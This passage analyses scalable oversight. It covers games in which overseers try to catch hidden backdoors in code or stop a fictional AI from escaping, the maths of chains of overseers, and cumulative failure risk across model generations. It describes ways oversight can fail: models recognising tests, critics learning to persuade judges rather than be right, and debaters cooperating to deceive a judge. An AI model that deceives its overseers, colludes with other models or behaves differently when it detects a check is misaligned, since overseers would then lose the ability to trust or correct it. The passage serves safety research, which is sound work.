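The researchers tested models in four games. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a hidden killer among its members. In Debate, the overseer judges which side wins. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a malicious function hidden in a program, and in Wargames, it tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping. The researchers then compared the models' ratings in these games with their general ability, measured by their Chatbot Arena scores. Those scores come from users' votes, so they measure approval as well as ability.

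In every game except Backdoor Code, general ability improved a model's play as overseer more than as adversary. In Backdoor Code, stronger models succeeded more often as adversaries, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. These results count against the widening premise because they suggest that oversight would become easier in three of the four games if overseers and adversaries improved equally.

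Oversight succeeds less often, however, when the adversary is more capable than the overseer. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the researchers estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. All four estimates are extrapolations, because the general ratings of the models in the study spanned only 274 points. The researchers also instructed the models to play the adversary, and a model that had learned deception through training might behave differently.

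The estimates already assume the best number of steps in a chain of overseers. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Each step is easier than overseeing the final model directly, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to both of a model's ratings in the game. The chance that a chain of *n* steps succeeds is then

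p(n) = (1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400))^(−n)

A is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and D is the gap in their ratings in the game. In one of the cases that Engels and colleagues plot, A is 500 and D is 300. The formula gives these results:

| Steps | Overseer's lead in each step | Success in each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
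| 2 | −50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | +33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | +75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Two steps are best, but they add only about three percentage points. The gain is small because an overseer in this case leads an adversary of equal general ability by only 200 points, so it wins just 76% of the time even when the next model is hardly stronger than itself. A long chain of such steps is almost certain to fail somewhere.

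The outcome is very different if overseeing is much easier than evading oversight. With A at 1,500 and D still at 300, the overseer leads an equally able adversary by 1,200 points. A single step again succeeds 15.1% of the time, but a chain of eight succeeds 97.7% of the time. Chains of overseers therefore amplify any advantage the checker has over the producer, but can't make up for the lack of one.

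### Keeping pace indefinitely

Even a very reliable chain of oversight eventually fails if the risk at each step stays the same. If each generation of models has a 95% chance of success, the chance that none has failed drops below half after 14 generations. At 99%, this takes 69 generations. Oversight can last only if the risk shrinks quickly enough. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the chance of never failing is about 90%.

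That standard is appropriate for a disaster that nobody could undo, such as the takeover that worried Cotra and Yudkowsky. It is much too strict for ordinary sycophancy, because a developer can withdraw a flattering model after release, as OpenAI did. Defenders of repair can accept some failures here, as long as they prevent the number of undetected errors from growing.

If models produce a growing number of convincing errors, evaluators must catch a larger share of them to keep the number missed from rising. Suppose a model makes 100 such errors and its evaluators catch 90. If the number of errors doubles with each generation, evaluators must catch 95% of the next model's errors to miss only ten, then 97.5%, and after ten generations about 99.99%. This may be possible, because the progress that makes models more convincing also makes them better critics, as Saunders and colleagues found.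 But the two won't necessarily continue to improve at the same rate.

If a critic model is trained to win the judge's approval, the argument about approval applies to the critic too, and the behaviour of Kenton and colleagues' critics shows that this happens in practice. In a separate test, the researchers trained critics using the answer key. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved slowly. The difficulty was in persuading the judge, so a more capable critic may add little if the judge stays the same.

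One reply is that helpers don't need to be honest if they compete, because an opponent can expose a critic's bluff. The experiment with the weakened judge supports this, since letting the solver reply made the verdicts more accurate, but the solver's replies also escalated into capital letters and accusations. Competition favors honesty only where lies are easier to expose than to tell. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same mistakes, and Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

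Developers can also check helpers on questions whose answers they know. If a helper gets a reward of *a* for misleading the judge when nobody checks and a penalty of *b* when somebody does, misleading raises its expected reward only when the chance of a check is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the penalty is nine times the reward, checking one case in ten is enough to remove the incentive.

This works only if the critic can't tell which cases people will check. Problems with known answers tend to look different from requests for personal advice, and recent models often recognise tests. Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to do the mathematics, so they suspect that even a few exploitable problems in the training data could have a large effect. Spot checks would be a stronger safeguard if honesty spread from checked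 to unchecked questions just as easily, but the theory of the direct translator and the human simulator doesn't guarantee that it does.

Slower progress would give evaluators time to catch up, which helps if people use that time to make overseers better at overseeing. In the worked case, an extra 200 points of overseer skill at every level would raise the best attainable success rate from 18% to 50%. Smaller steps between generations are not enough on their own. In the same case, four steps of 125 points succeed less often than two steps of 250, because each extra step is another chance to fail.
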